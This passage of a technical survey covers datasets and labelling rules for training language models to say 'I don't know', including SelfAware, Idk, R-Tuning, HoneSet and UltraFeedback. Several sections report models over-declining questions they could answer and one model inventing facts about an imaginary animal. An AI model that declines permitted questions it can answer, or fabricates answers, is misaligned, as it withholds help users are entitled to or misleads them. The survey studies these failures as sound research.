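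*BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark for honesty, takes all 7,648 of its "unknown" questions from SelfAware and the unanswerable parts of UnknownBench. A model fine-tuned on either set would already have seen many of these questions, so it needs to be tested on different ones.

### What the wording gives away

A model trained to decline these questions may learn to recognize a type of question without learning the limits of its own knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes this criticism of SelfAware, arguing that spotting its unanswerable questions is mainly reading comprehension. One of these questions is whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deepest sea. A reader can recognize this as a matter of taste without knowing anything about space or the sea.

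Invented words are a stronger clue that a question can't be answered. When Cheng and colleagues prompted Llama-2-7b-chat to admit ignorance, it declined 91.7 per cent of the ALCUNA questions. With the same prompt, it declined only about 54 per cent of the TriviaQA questions and 55 per cent of the NaturalQuestions questions that it could not answer reliably. Part of this gap arises because the researchers counted a question as unknown if even one of ten sampled answers was wrong, so the model had good reason to attempt some of the questions in the two ordinary sets. Even so, a model that declines nearly every question about made-up entities may still guess at half the real questions it can't answer.

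Models don't necessarily use the clue unless someone prompts or trains them to. Liu and colleagues gave UnknownBench to a range of models without telling them to decline:

| Model | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Accuracy on RefuNQ's answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.1% | 12.1% | 53.7% |
| Mistral-7B (instruct) | 53.8% | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama-2 (chat, 7B) | 25.5% | 10.1% | 32.8% |

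Vicuna-13B, another open chat model, answered that the main predators of the "Ruksoup", an imaginary animal, are humans, who eat it. UnknownBench is therefore a hard test for a model that hasn't been trained to abstain. A high score after such training is less informative, since the model may only have learned to detect strange words. Researchers could test this by replacing the invented names with real but very obscure ones and checking whether the model still declines to answer.

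FalseQA avoids strange words, but many of its premises are absurd enough to reject by common sense, such as the premise that plants like playing computer games. "I don't know" is also a poor target answer for these questions. The correct response to a question about why human blood is colourless is that it is red, and a model trained to say "I don't know" would fail to give a correction it could have made.

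The answerable questions cause a different problem, because a particular model may not know the answers. Yin and colleagues reason that models probably know the answers to SelfAware's answerable questions because Wikipedia contains those answers. Yet in their own tests, GPT-4 answered only 42.64 per cent correctly, and an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, only 10.61 per cent. The last column of the table above shows the same problem in RefuNQ. Training Llama-2-7B to answer every answerable RefuNQ question and decline the rest would teach it to guess, because it had been getting roughly two-thirds of the answerable questions wrong.

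Training can also appear to transfer better than it does when the training and test sets were built in similar ways. Amayuelas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on Known-Unknown Questions, and its F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions in SelfAware rose from 0.469 to 0.739. But the answerable questions in both datasets come from SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and both teams used the same program to choose the ones most similar to their unanswerable questions. A model could therefore improve on both datasets by learning to tell encyclopaedia questions from speculative ones.

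### Labels that go out of date

Some unanswerable questions later become answerable. Amayuelas and colleagues collected 3,437 unknown questions, of which 659 concern the future and 437 concern unsolved problems, together almost a third. If one of those problems is solved, models trained on the dataset afterward would learn to say that it is still unsolved.

Whether a question about the future stays unanswerable depends on whether its date is relative or fixed. "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" is as unanswerable now as it was in 2023, because the ten years start whenever someone asks. A SelfAware question about the fastest form of transport in 2050 will have an answer in 2050. Developers can keep questions with relative dates and attach an expiry date to those with fixed dates.

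The answers to answerable questions can also go out of date. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* gives the example "How old is Barack Obama?", a type of question found in several popular test sets. The correct answer changes every year, so a labelling program that relies on an old answer key will mark a correct reply wrong and record the question as unknown. The paper also points out that models handle time badly, which makes errors on such questions predictable from the wording alone. A model could learn to decline whenever a question mentions age or recency, even if it has the relevant date of birth.

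### Fine-tuning sets with abstaining answers

The Idk dataset avoids most of these clues by starting from ordinary trivia questions. Cheng and colleagues split TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions into 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for validation, and used 11,313 questions from its development set for testing. For each question, they sampled ten replies from the model they intended to train, and a program checked whether each reply contained the correct answer. Earlier research found that such text matching agrees with human graders about 90 per cent of the time on TriviaQA.

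Cheng and colleagues also measured the cost of borrowing another model's labels. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat three times, once on its own labels and once each on labels from two other 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows what it then did with the TriviaQA test questions:

| Source of labels | Answered correctly | Declined, unknown | Declined, known | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
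| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

Training Llama on other models' labels made it decline far too often, but didn't make it hallucinate more. With Baichuan's labels, it declined to answer 89 per cent of all questions, including most of those it knew. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mismatched labels, though, because the Mistral and Baichuan sets also contain more "I don't know" examples than Llama's own. That higher proportion probably causes some of the extra abstention, and would do so even if every label were right for Llama. A fairer comparison would use the same share of abstentions in all three training sets.

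R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty also label questions by testing the model. R-Tuning's targets keep an answer and add "sure" or "unsure", while Alignment for Honesty, according to Wen and colleagues, replaced wrong or uncertain replies with "I don't know" and trained on the result. The labels in both sets describe models from 2023 or earlier, so the labeling procedure is more useful for training a newer model than the labels themselves.

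Wen and colleagues also note that such datasets tend to use only a few question and reply formats. They suggest that more varied subjects and ways of abstaining might help the behaviour carry over to new situations. Idk is an extreme case, since every question is trivia and every abstention uses the same sentence.

The Recall Rewrite data are more varied. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) released them in *Stick to What You Know* for two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo 3 7B. The data start from 3,468 opening requests in Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers and other crowd workers. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5-mini splits each reference reply into claims and writes five questions to test each claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers each question twice. GPT-5-mini then removes the claims that the base model can't recall consistently and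 rewrites what is left, or writes a refusal if too little remains. For Qwen, 79.4 per cent of the claims that required knowledge were kept.

These are the kinds of requests people actually make, so their wording makes the need to abstain less obvious. The release also includes the test questions, the base model's answers and the verdict on each answer, so other teams can apply a stricter or looser standard without sampling again. The weak point is the reliance on GPT-5-mini, which performs every step except answering the test questions. If it misreads a claim or writes a question that reveals the answer, the error carries through to the training data.

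Qwen declined 4 of 500 requests for a person's biography after training on the original Open Assistant replies, and 252 after training on the rewritten replies. In the biographies it did write, the share of claims supported by evidence rose from 36.0 to 56.2 per cent, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues therefore describe the result as a more conservative policy and caution against reading it as better factual writing at equal coverage.

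### HoneSet and requests beyond a model's abilities

HoneSet concerns a language model's abilities more than its knowledge. *HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu et al., 2024) argues that factual questions make a poor shared test of honesty, because one model may have learned who was mayor of Chicago in 1895 and another may not. HoneSet instead uses requests that a text-only model without tools should be unable to fulfil. Its six categories include live information, images and sound, physical sensation, and requests with missing or mistaken details.

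Experts in each category wrote the first queries, and GPT-4 produced more in the same style. The team converted the queries into numerical representations of their meaning, removed any that were too similar, and had human annotators filter the rest. One example is "Can you pull up the real-time subscriber count for PewDiePie on Youtube?" A dishonest model makes up a number, and an honest but unhelpful one simply declines. Gao and colleagues want the model to explain that it has no access to live data and tell the user how to find the figure.

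HoneSet contains only queries, so a developer has to generate replies and judge them. Gao and colleagues built preference pairs from scored replies and applied DPO in two stages, after training for honesty and helpfulness at once gave unsatisfactory results. The first stage paired an honest reply with a dishonest one, both with overall scores below a set threshold. They left out pairs of very different quality, which they expected to be harder to learn from. In the second stage, both replies were honest and scored above the threshold, and the model learned to prefer the more helpful one.

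The reported improvements on HoneSet are 65.3 per cent for Llama3-8b and 124.7 per cent for Mistral-7b, on a combined measure of honesty and helpfulness scored by a language model judge. These are relative gains in the judge's score, so we can't use them to work out how many errors were avoided. HoneSet also has no control group of answerable requests, so we can't tell from its scores whether a model has started adding disclaimers to requests it could fulfil.

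HoneSet goes out of date faster than the question sets do. Many current models can process images and search the web, so "I can't access live data" may be false for them. Gao and colleagues give e¹⁰ as a calculation on which a model should warn that it may be wrong, but a model with a calculator can return 22,026.47 without a warning. Before training on HoneSet, a developer should remove every query that the finished system, including its tools, will be able to handle.

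### General preference sets that score honesty

UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture look attractive because they are much larger. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026), a study of where language models' writing habits come from, describes both sets. For UltraFeedback, models from 2023 and earlier wrote about 256,000 replies. Each reply followed one principle, drawn at random and added to the model's instructions: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, harmlessness or "verbalized calibration", which means stating a level of confidence. GPT-4 then rated the replies, and the ratings yielded about 61,000 preference pairs. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated replies from 24 models on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness.

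UltraFeedback's definition of honesty comes close to the aim of abstention training: "LLMs should know what they (don't) know and express uncertainty towards the given problem." But honesty is one of four scores, and the others can outweigh it. Suppose a user asks when a minor poet first visited Lisbon, and a judge gives two replies these invented scores out of 5:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
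|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the spring of 1931." | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.75 |
| "I don't know when he first went there." | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.50 |

If the average score determines the preferred reply, the pair trains the model to prefer the guess, even though the judge gave the other reply full marks for honesty. If the judge had recognized that 1931 was wrong and scored that reply 1 for truthfulness, the guess's average would have fallen to 3.25 and the admission of ignorance would have been preferred. Because the labels depend on the judge's knowledge, they are least reliable on obscure facts, where the judge is likely to have as little information as the model it is rating and where abstention matters most.

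Not all of the roughly 331,000 pairs in the two sets teach honesty, and the totals don't show how many reward an admission of uncertainty. Zamaraeva and colleagues counted phrases such as "rather than" and "not only... but" in the preferred and rejected replies, but they did not count admissions of ignorance.

A useful count would have to include both the pairs in which the reply admitting uncertainty was preferred and those in which a confident reply was preferred to it. If a dataset has 600 pairs of the first kind and 900 of the second, it may on the whole teach the model to guess. Automatic detection would probably be too inaccurate to produce this count. Suppose 1 per cent of UltraFeedback's preferred replies, or 610, admit ignorance. A detector with the error rates of the one in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* would find about 550 of them and wrongly flag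 some 11,700 others. Reading a random sample of a thousand pairs by hand would give a better estimate.

There is some indirect evidence that judges favour confident prose. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that a reply containing an emphatic construction such as "not only fast but also reliable" had 39 per cent higher odds of winning in UltraFeedback and 14 per cent higher odds in Tülu 3, after allowing for length. Human raters showed a similar preference in two other datasets, where the odds were 41 and 13 per cent higher, so replacing the AI judge with people might not remove the preference.

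UltraFeedback assigned principles to models at random. Models told to be honest had 32 per cent lower odds of using the emphatic construction than models told to be helpful, and those told to state their confidence had 28 per cent lower odds. GPT-4 therefore tended to prefer replies with a construction that honesty instructions made less common. This does not show that GPT-4 penalized honest doubt, because a reply can use the construction and still be accurate and suitably cautious, and the replies that used it may have been better in other respects.

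Raters may also mark down abstentions for being short. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters prefer longer replies, and "I don't know" is usually shorter than an attempted answer. This preference would affect replies that explain what is missing, like those in Known-Unknown Questions, less than bare refusals.

UltraFeedback is still useful because it records which principle each reply followed, so a developer can look for expressions of uncertainty in the replies written under the honesty and calibration principles. The preference labels need to be checked separately, ideally against a known correct answer. A pair is suitable for abstention training if the preferred reply admits doubt and the rejected one is wrong. However, the replies come from older models, and the model being trained may easily answer a question that one of them couldn't.

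## Sorting questions into known and unknown for one model

A developer creates model-specific labels by testing the model that is about to be trained on questions with known accepted answers, such as those in TriviaQA, without giving it a search tool. A program or a second model grades its responses against the accepted answers. A rule then turns the grades into a label, "known" or "unknown", which determines whether the training example will contain an answer or an admission of ignorance.

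Testing a model with questions measures what it can produce, which isn't quite the same as what it has stored. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may answer a question correctly but fail when someone rewords it. They use correct answers as a proxy for knowledge because nobody can yet read a model's knowledge directly from its weights.

### Three labelling rules

Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Burkina Faso ten times, and it replies "Ouagadougou" seven times, "Bamako" twice and "Niamey" once.

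In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues have the model answer each question once. They label the question known if the answer matches the key and unknown otherwise. With one randomly sampled answer, the Burkina Faso question has a 70 per cent chance of being labelled known. Using the model's most probable answer would give the same label every time, but it wouldn't distinguish a question the model gets right seven times in ten from one it always gets right.

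For the Idk dataset, Cheng and colleagues sample ten answers to each question and label it known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. They sample at a temperature of 1.0, where the model chooses words in proportion to their probability, rather than at 0, where it always chooses the most probable word. The example question scores 0.7, so it is known at a threshold of 0.5 and unknown at 1.0. Cheng and colleagues use a threshold of 1.0 for their main dataset, while Yang and colleagues use 0.1, so one correct answer in ten is enough.

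R-Tuning-U, a variant from Zhang and colleagues, sorts questions without comparing any answer to a key. It also samples ten answers, at a temperature of 0.7, and measures how much they disagree by their entropy:

u = −Σⱼ p(aⱼ|q) ln p(aⱼ|q),

where p(aⱼ|q) is the share of the answers to question q that give answer aⱼ. The example has shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so u = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30. The developer ranks all the questions by entropy and labels the most uncertain half unknown.

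| Rule | Answers per question | Compares with a key? | Label in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer (R-Tuning) | 1 | Yes | Known, with 70% probability |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 10 | Yes | Known |
| Threshold of 1.0 (Idk) | 10 | Yes | Unknown |
| Entropy (R-Tuning-U) | 10 | No | Depends on the other questions |

The entropy rule has two weaknesses. If a model gives the wrong answer "Bamako" all ten times, the entropy is 0 and the question counts as known. R-Tuning-U then trains the model to give the correct answer and say it is sure, which teaches it to claim certainty about a fact it didn't know. The correct answer comes from the key, so the key is still needed to write the training examples, though not to sort the questions. The rule also labels a fixed half of the questions "unknown", which is arbitrary. If a strong model reliably answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly, at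 least 40 per cent of all the questions will be ones it gets right but that are labelled "unknown".

### How much of a label is luck

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each of ten independent tries, it gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰, which is about 0.60 for p = 0.95. With a threshold of 1.0, about four in ten of the questions that the model gets right 95% of the time will therefore become examples of when to say "I don't know".

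The table shows the chance that a question gets the label "known":

| Chance of a right answer per try | One answer | At least 1 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

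Every threshold has a region where the label is close to a coin toss, and changing the threshold only moves that region. At a threshold of 0.1, which Yang and colleagues use, the region lies among questions the model nearly always gets wrong. They take one of the model's own correct answers as the training target for a known question, so a lucky answer to a question the model gets right one time in twenty can become a target. More samples help at a threshold of 0.5, because the observed share of correct answers settles closer to p, the model's true probability of answering correctly. At 1.0, more samples make the test stricter, and a question with p = 0.95 would pass a test of twenty out of twenty only 36 per cent of the time.

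Lucky guesses are much more common on multiple-choice questions. A model guessing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the one-answer rule would label a quarter of the questions it guesses on as known. A threshold of 0.1 over ten answers would label 94 per cent of them as known. Requiring all ten answers to be correct removes nearly all of these errors if the guesses vary, but a model that habitually picks option B will still pass whenever B is correct.

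One remedy is to drop the doubtful questions. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) labels a question known if at least seven sampled answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and drops the rest. With ten samples, this rule would label almost every question with p = 0.95 as known. It would drop about two-thirds of those with p = 0.5 and split the remainder evenly between the two labels.

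An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, filter by the model's internal state instead. They use 10,000 TriviaQA questions to train a linear probe, which predicts from the model's activations x whether its answer will be right. The probe draws a flat boundary between the two groups, and a question's distance from that boundary is

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. Questions close to the boundary include lucky guesses and correct knowledge that failed on a matter of format. The researchers keep only the quarter of the remaining questions that lie farthest from the boundary, take the label from the side on which each one falls, and fine-tune on those.

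The experiment compares the filtered version with two methods that select questions at random: R-Tuning and a version that takes its labels from the probe. The filtered version reads the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model writes an answer. The scores below, out of 100, combine how well a model answers known questions with how well it declines unknown ones.

| Model and test set | R-Tuning | Probe labels, random selection | Probe labels, filtered |
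|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Llama3-8B, SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 59.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The last two columns differ only in which questions the researchers selected, and filtering out doubtful questions gave higher scores in all eight rows. The test sets still contained doubtful questions, so the improvement didn't come from an easier test. Some gains are under two points, so the results support removing doubtful questions but don't suggest that label noise is the main obstacle.

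### What a high or low threshold does

A model that learned its labels perfectly would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded the threshold for labeling a question known. By Chow's rule, choosing a threshold t is therefore equivalent to setting a penalty of t/(1 − t) points per error.

Chance makes this less exact at the extremes. A question has an even chance of passing a ten-out-of-ten test when p is about 0.93, which corresponds to a penalty of about 14 points. For the one-in-ten test, the chance is even at p = 0.07, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.07 points. The two thresholds in the published datasets thus imply penalties that differ by a factor of nearly 200. A threshold of 1.0 suits a system where a false answer does serious damage, and 0.1 suits one where users can easily check a guess.

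Both teams found the expected trade-off when they varied the threshold. When Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold, Llama-2-7b-chat gave fewer correct answers and declined more of the questions labelled unknown. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a higher threshold increased both prudence and over-conservativeness.

Cheng and colleagues also conclude that a high threshold helps a model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, because the combined share of correct answers and correct abstentions rose. This conclusion is less well supported because the test questions are labeled the same way as the training questions. Raising the threshold therefore also changes which abstentions count as correct. Declining the Burkina Faso question, for example, counts as a mistake at a threshold of 0.5 but as correct at 1.0, even if the model hasn't changed. Testing every version of the model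 against one fixed set of labels would avoid this problem.

The threshold also changes how many training examples contain an abstention, and a model trained on more abstentions tends to decline more often. Yang and colleagues control the mix by choosing questions so that the model's most probable answer is right for half of them and wrong for the other half. But they report that only around a quarter of the resulting 8,000 questions were unknown to the model. With a threshold of 0.1, a question can count as known even if the model's most probable answer is wrong.

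Another version of Yang and colleagues' method uses no threshold. It keeps all ten samples as separate training examples and replaces only the wrong ones with "I don't know". The Burkina Faso question would appear seven times with its answer and three times with an abstention. This preserves the difference between seven and ten correct answers but makes the training set ten times as large.

### Grading the sampled answers

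The simplest grader is a string match, which accepts a reply if it contains an answer from the key. Cheng and colleagues justify this by citing *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), in which people graded the answers of five question-answering systems. String matching agreed with the human graders on 90 to 92 per cent of answers to a subset of TriviaQA, and on 80 to 90 per cent for Natural Questions.

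| System and test | Right, by human graders | Right, by string match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 78.4% | 71.0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 90.2% | 82.1% | 91.1% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 65.5% | 50.7% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4, Natural Questions | 78.8% | 61.8% | 82.5% |

Nearly all of string matching's mistakes are correct answers marked wrong. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, it disagreed with humans on 17.5 per cent of answers and put the model's accuracy 17 points too low, so correct answers marked wrong must account for about 17.3 of those 17.5 points. For example, the answer key might list "Lionel Messi" while the model writes "Leo Messi". If the model writes that in all ten samples, it scores zero out of ten and learns to decline a question it can answer. Extra samples don't help, because string matching makes the same mistake on each one.

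The answer key can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues removed 590 of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 62 of 2,000 from TriviaQA because the answers change over time or were evidently incorrect. Yang and colleagues found a TriviaQA question where the answer marked correct is that Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, though they know of no conclusive evidence that he was. If a model answers that he wasn't, the question is labeled "unknown" for that model.

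A language model used as a grader can recognise "Leo Messi" as a correct answer, but it also makes mistakes. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 agreed with human grading on 93.6 per cent of the short answers from one system, compared with 89.7 per cent for string matching. On Bing Chat's long replies, it agreed on only 69.5 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for string matching. A second human grader agreed with the first on 95.5 to 96.8 per cent of answers across the five systems. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem with long replies by having ChatGPT first extract a short answer, then compare it with the answer key.

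GPT-3.5 is an old model to use as a judge, and later work favours language-model judges over text matching. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trained models on knowledge scores from three graders: a language model, a measure of word overlap and an exact match. The language model's scores produced the best expressions of uncertainty, including the most accurate use of "I don't know". A developer can check any grader with little effort by reading a sample of the questions that scored zero out of ten, where systematic grading errors are likely to collect.

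A model can answer a question wrongly for reasons unrelated to what it knows. When Yang and colleagues used a prompt that allowed Qwen-Chat-7B to decline, the model stopped returning valid replies, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 44.4 to 1.5 per cent. Labelling questions with that prompt would have marked almost all of them as unknown.

### What sampling costs and how long labels last

The Idk dataset covers 98,935 questions, so Cheng and colleagues had to generate almost a million replies for each model, with a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply. The one-answer rule needs a tenth as many. Yang and colleagues generate fewer replies by having the model answer each candidate question once, selecting 8,000 questions, and sampling ten answers only for those.

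With a threshold of 1.0, a developer could stop at the first wrong answer, since the question can no longer meet the threshold. But a full set of ten grades lets the developer try another threshold later without generating new answers. Cheng and colleagues built ten datasets from one round of sampling this way.

Labels describe one version of a model, and even a short round of further training can make them wrong. Yang and colleagues had Llama-2-13B-chat write simple questions on 22 topics and kept 1,000 that it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with the dataset's own answers, including some the model had no way of knowing. Afterwards it answered only 87.7 per cent of the original 1,000 questions correctly, so if they had all been labelled "known", about one label in eight would now be wrong.

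A developer should therefore label questions as known or unknown using the exact version of the model to be trained, after any other fine-tuning, and sample its answers again before a second round of abstention training. The prompt should match the one in the finished system, since different wording can also change the answers.

### The R-Tuning experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the one-answer rule on three base models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, using nine datasets. They trained the models to follow each answer with a statement of certainty or uncertainty. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on every question with its correct answer and no such statement.

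Each single-task experiment used one dataset for training, either ParaRel, which asks for simple facts such as a politician's citizenship, or MMLU, which contains exam questions. The training set had 5,575 questions for ParaRel and 2,448 for MMLU. The training questions came from half of the subject areas, and questions from the other half served as the out-of-domain test. The table gives average precision, and bold marks the cases where ordinary fine-tuning beat R-Tuning.

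| Test | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in domain | 3B | 92.89 | 93.23 | 93.33 |
| | 7B | 93.32 | 93.64 | 94.39 |
| | 13B | 94.00 | 94.44 | 95.39 |
| ParaRel, out of domain | 3B | 68.42 | 69.41 | 71.98 |
| | 7B | **78.08** | 74.61 | 76.44 |
| | 13B | 64.12 | 77.30 | 80.87 |
| MMLU, in domain | 3B | 24.19 | 24.96 | 24.60 |
| | 7B | 58.16 | 59.05 | 64.69 |
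| | 13B | 51.93 | 68.87 | 66.00 |
| MMLU, out of domain | 3B | **26.08** | 24.75 | 25.52 |
| | 7B | 66.38 | 68.69 | 67.70 |
| | 13B | 67.38 | 77.41 | 72.66 |

R-Tuning scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, but by less than one point in six of them. The large gains are all at 13B, and two of them are partly due to a weak baseline, since with ordinary fine-tuning the 13B model scored well below the 7B model on the same test. Zhang and colleagues attribute these low baseline scores to poor calibration after ordinary fine-tuning, but they could also reflect variation between training runs.

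Sorting by entropy (R-Tuning-U) worked about as well as sorting by the answer key (R-Tuning). R-Tuning-U scored higher in eight of the twelve cases, including all six on ParaRel. In all twelve, it also beat an ordinary fine-tuned model whose confidence was measured by the agreement among ten answers to each test question. That baseline was weaker than it may seem, because ranking answers by the ordinary model's own probabilities scored higher than agreement in eight of the twelve cases.

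For the multi-task experiments, the researchers mixed ParaRel and MMLU with three more datasets: HotpotQA, and the claim-checking sets WiCE and FEVER. HaluEval-QA was the out-of-domain test. Each cell gives R-Tuning's average precision, then that of ordinary fine-tuning:

| Test | 3B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 69.79 / 69.62 | 77.45 / **77.91** | 77.69 / 72.67 |
| MMLU | 24.38 / **24.39** | 54.19 / **63.88** | 73.81 / **74.95** |
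| WiCE | 56.74 / **61.05** | 55.02 / **65.47** | 71.12 / 67.17 |
| HotpotQA | 46.54 / 36.90 | 57.57 / 41.92 | 57.99 / 44.76 |
| FEVER | 94.22 / 85.38 | 93.30 / 88.24 | 95.23 / 94.99 |
| HaluEval-QA | 73.85 / 72.11 | 77.17 / 76.22 | 80.36 / 75.73 |

Ordinary fine-tuning won six of the eighteen individual comparisons, including all three on MMLU, so Zhang and colleagues' description of R-Tuning as consistently better here is true only of the averages. At 7B, R-Tuning averages 69.11 and ordinary fine-tuning 68.94. Without HotpotQA, ordinary fine-tuning would lead by about three points.

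The multi-task results are also weaker evidence about memory than the single-task ones. HotpotQA, WiCE, FEVER and HaluEval-QA all supply a passage or evidence with the question, so "unknown" there often means that the model misread the text. The gains of one to five points on HaluEval-QA are evidence that the behaviour carries over to a new reading task, but they don't show that the model has learned which facts it remembers.

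Average precision also rises when a model answers more accurately. The two methods used different confidence scores, since R-Tuning's included the probability of saying "sure", which the ordinary model didn't have.

Before training, the 3B model got 21 per cent of the in-domain MMLU questions right, slightly worse than guessing, so the questions labelled "known" were largely lucky guesses. After it was trained on these labels to answer or abstain, it answered only 5.8 per cent of the questions and got 22 per cent of those right, barely more accurate than before. The 13B model started at 41 per cent, and after the same training it answered 43 per cent of the questions and got 57 per cent of those right.

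Even good labels may partly reflect how hard a question is for any model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo answer the training questions five times each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, its answers varied more on the questions that the smaller model got wrong. On ParaRel, the average entropy of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers was 0.744 for the questions LLaMA-13B got wrong and 0.436 for those it got right. A model trained on such labels could do fairly well by learning to recognise obscure questions, without learning much about which questions it can't answer itself.

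The last three datasets, FalseQA, NEC and SelfAware, supplied unanswerable questions. R-Tuning models declined between 87 and 99 per cent of them. Ordinary fine-tuned models declined between 1 and 35 per cent, and the base models between 2 and 28 per cent, although the prompt gave both the option to decline. The researchers used only unanswerable questions in this test, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100 per cent.

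## Writing the answers the model will imitate

Once a question has a label, someone has to write the reply that the model will learn to imitate. Take the capital of Burkina Faso again, which the example model named correctly in seven of ten samples. Published methods would turn it into quite different training examples:

| Form of target | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Replacement | "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." |
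| Doubt after the answer | "Ouagadougou", then "I am unsure" |
| Percentage before the answer | "I'm about 70% confident", then "Ouagadougou" |
| Words before the answer | "I'm fairly confident that" it is Ouagadougou |
| One copy per sample | Seven copies with "Ouagadougou" and three with the apology |

The first two rows assume a strict rule that labels the question unknown. If a looser rule labeled it known, the replacement method would train the model to answer just "Ouagadougou", and the next method would end the answer with "I am sure".

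### Replacing the answer

Replacement is the simplest choice, and there is some evidence for why it works. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier work by Kang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models respond to unknown questions in much the same way as they were trained to respond to unknown examples. A model therefore learns either to answer confidently or to apologise when it doesn't know, depending on which response those examples contain.

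Zhang and colleagues tested replacement as a variant of R-Tuning. The table shows how LLaMA-13B did on new ParaRel questions from the subject areas it had trained on, with the shares worked out from its accuracy and answer rate:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Replacement | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |

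Replacement removed most of the errors, but the model got far more questions right after ordinary fine-tuning. It hadn't trained on those questions, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. More likely, fine-tuning taught it how to answer this type of question. The labels came from the model before it had learned that, so they probably marked many questions as unknown that it could soon have answered. A developer could avoid some of this loss by fine-tuning on the question format first and labelling afterwards.

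The wording of the replacement matters too. Zhang and colleagues used 16 different phrases, including "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know". When they asked a trained model where Hippolyte Le Bas died, it replied that this was impossible to know, although he is known to have died in Paris. The model was right not to guess, but its reply was false because it implied that nobody could answer the question. Varied phrasing is safer if every phrase refers only to the model's own knowledge.

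### Keeping the answer and adding doubt

The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer and follows it with the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The model learns to continue with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Zhang and colleagues prefer this format to replacing answers with refusals, which discards correct answers that could be used in training and leaves the model unable to give both an answer and a level of certainty. A developer can also use the probability of "sure" as a confidence score and choose a threshold later.

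One weakness is that every answer in the training data is correct, including those followed by "I am unsure". The model therefore has to learn when to express doubt mainly from the question, but in use it has to judge its own answers, many of which are wrong.

Keeping the correct answer also means training the model on facts it doesn't know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that varied the share of fine-tuning examples containing new facts, using questions the model had to answer from memory. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that matched its existing knowledge, but as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. A 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, suggests that this happens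 because learning a new fact makes the words of the answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

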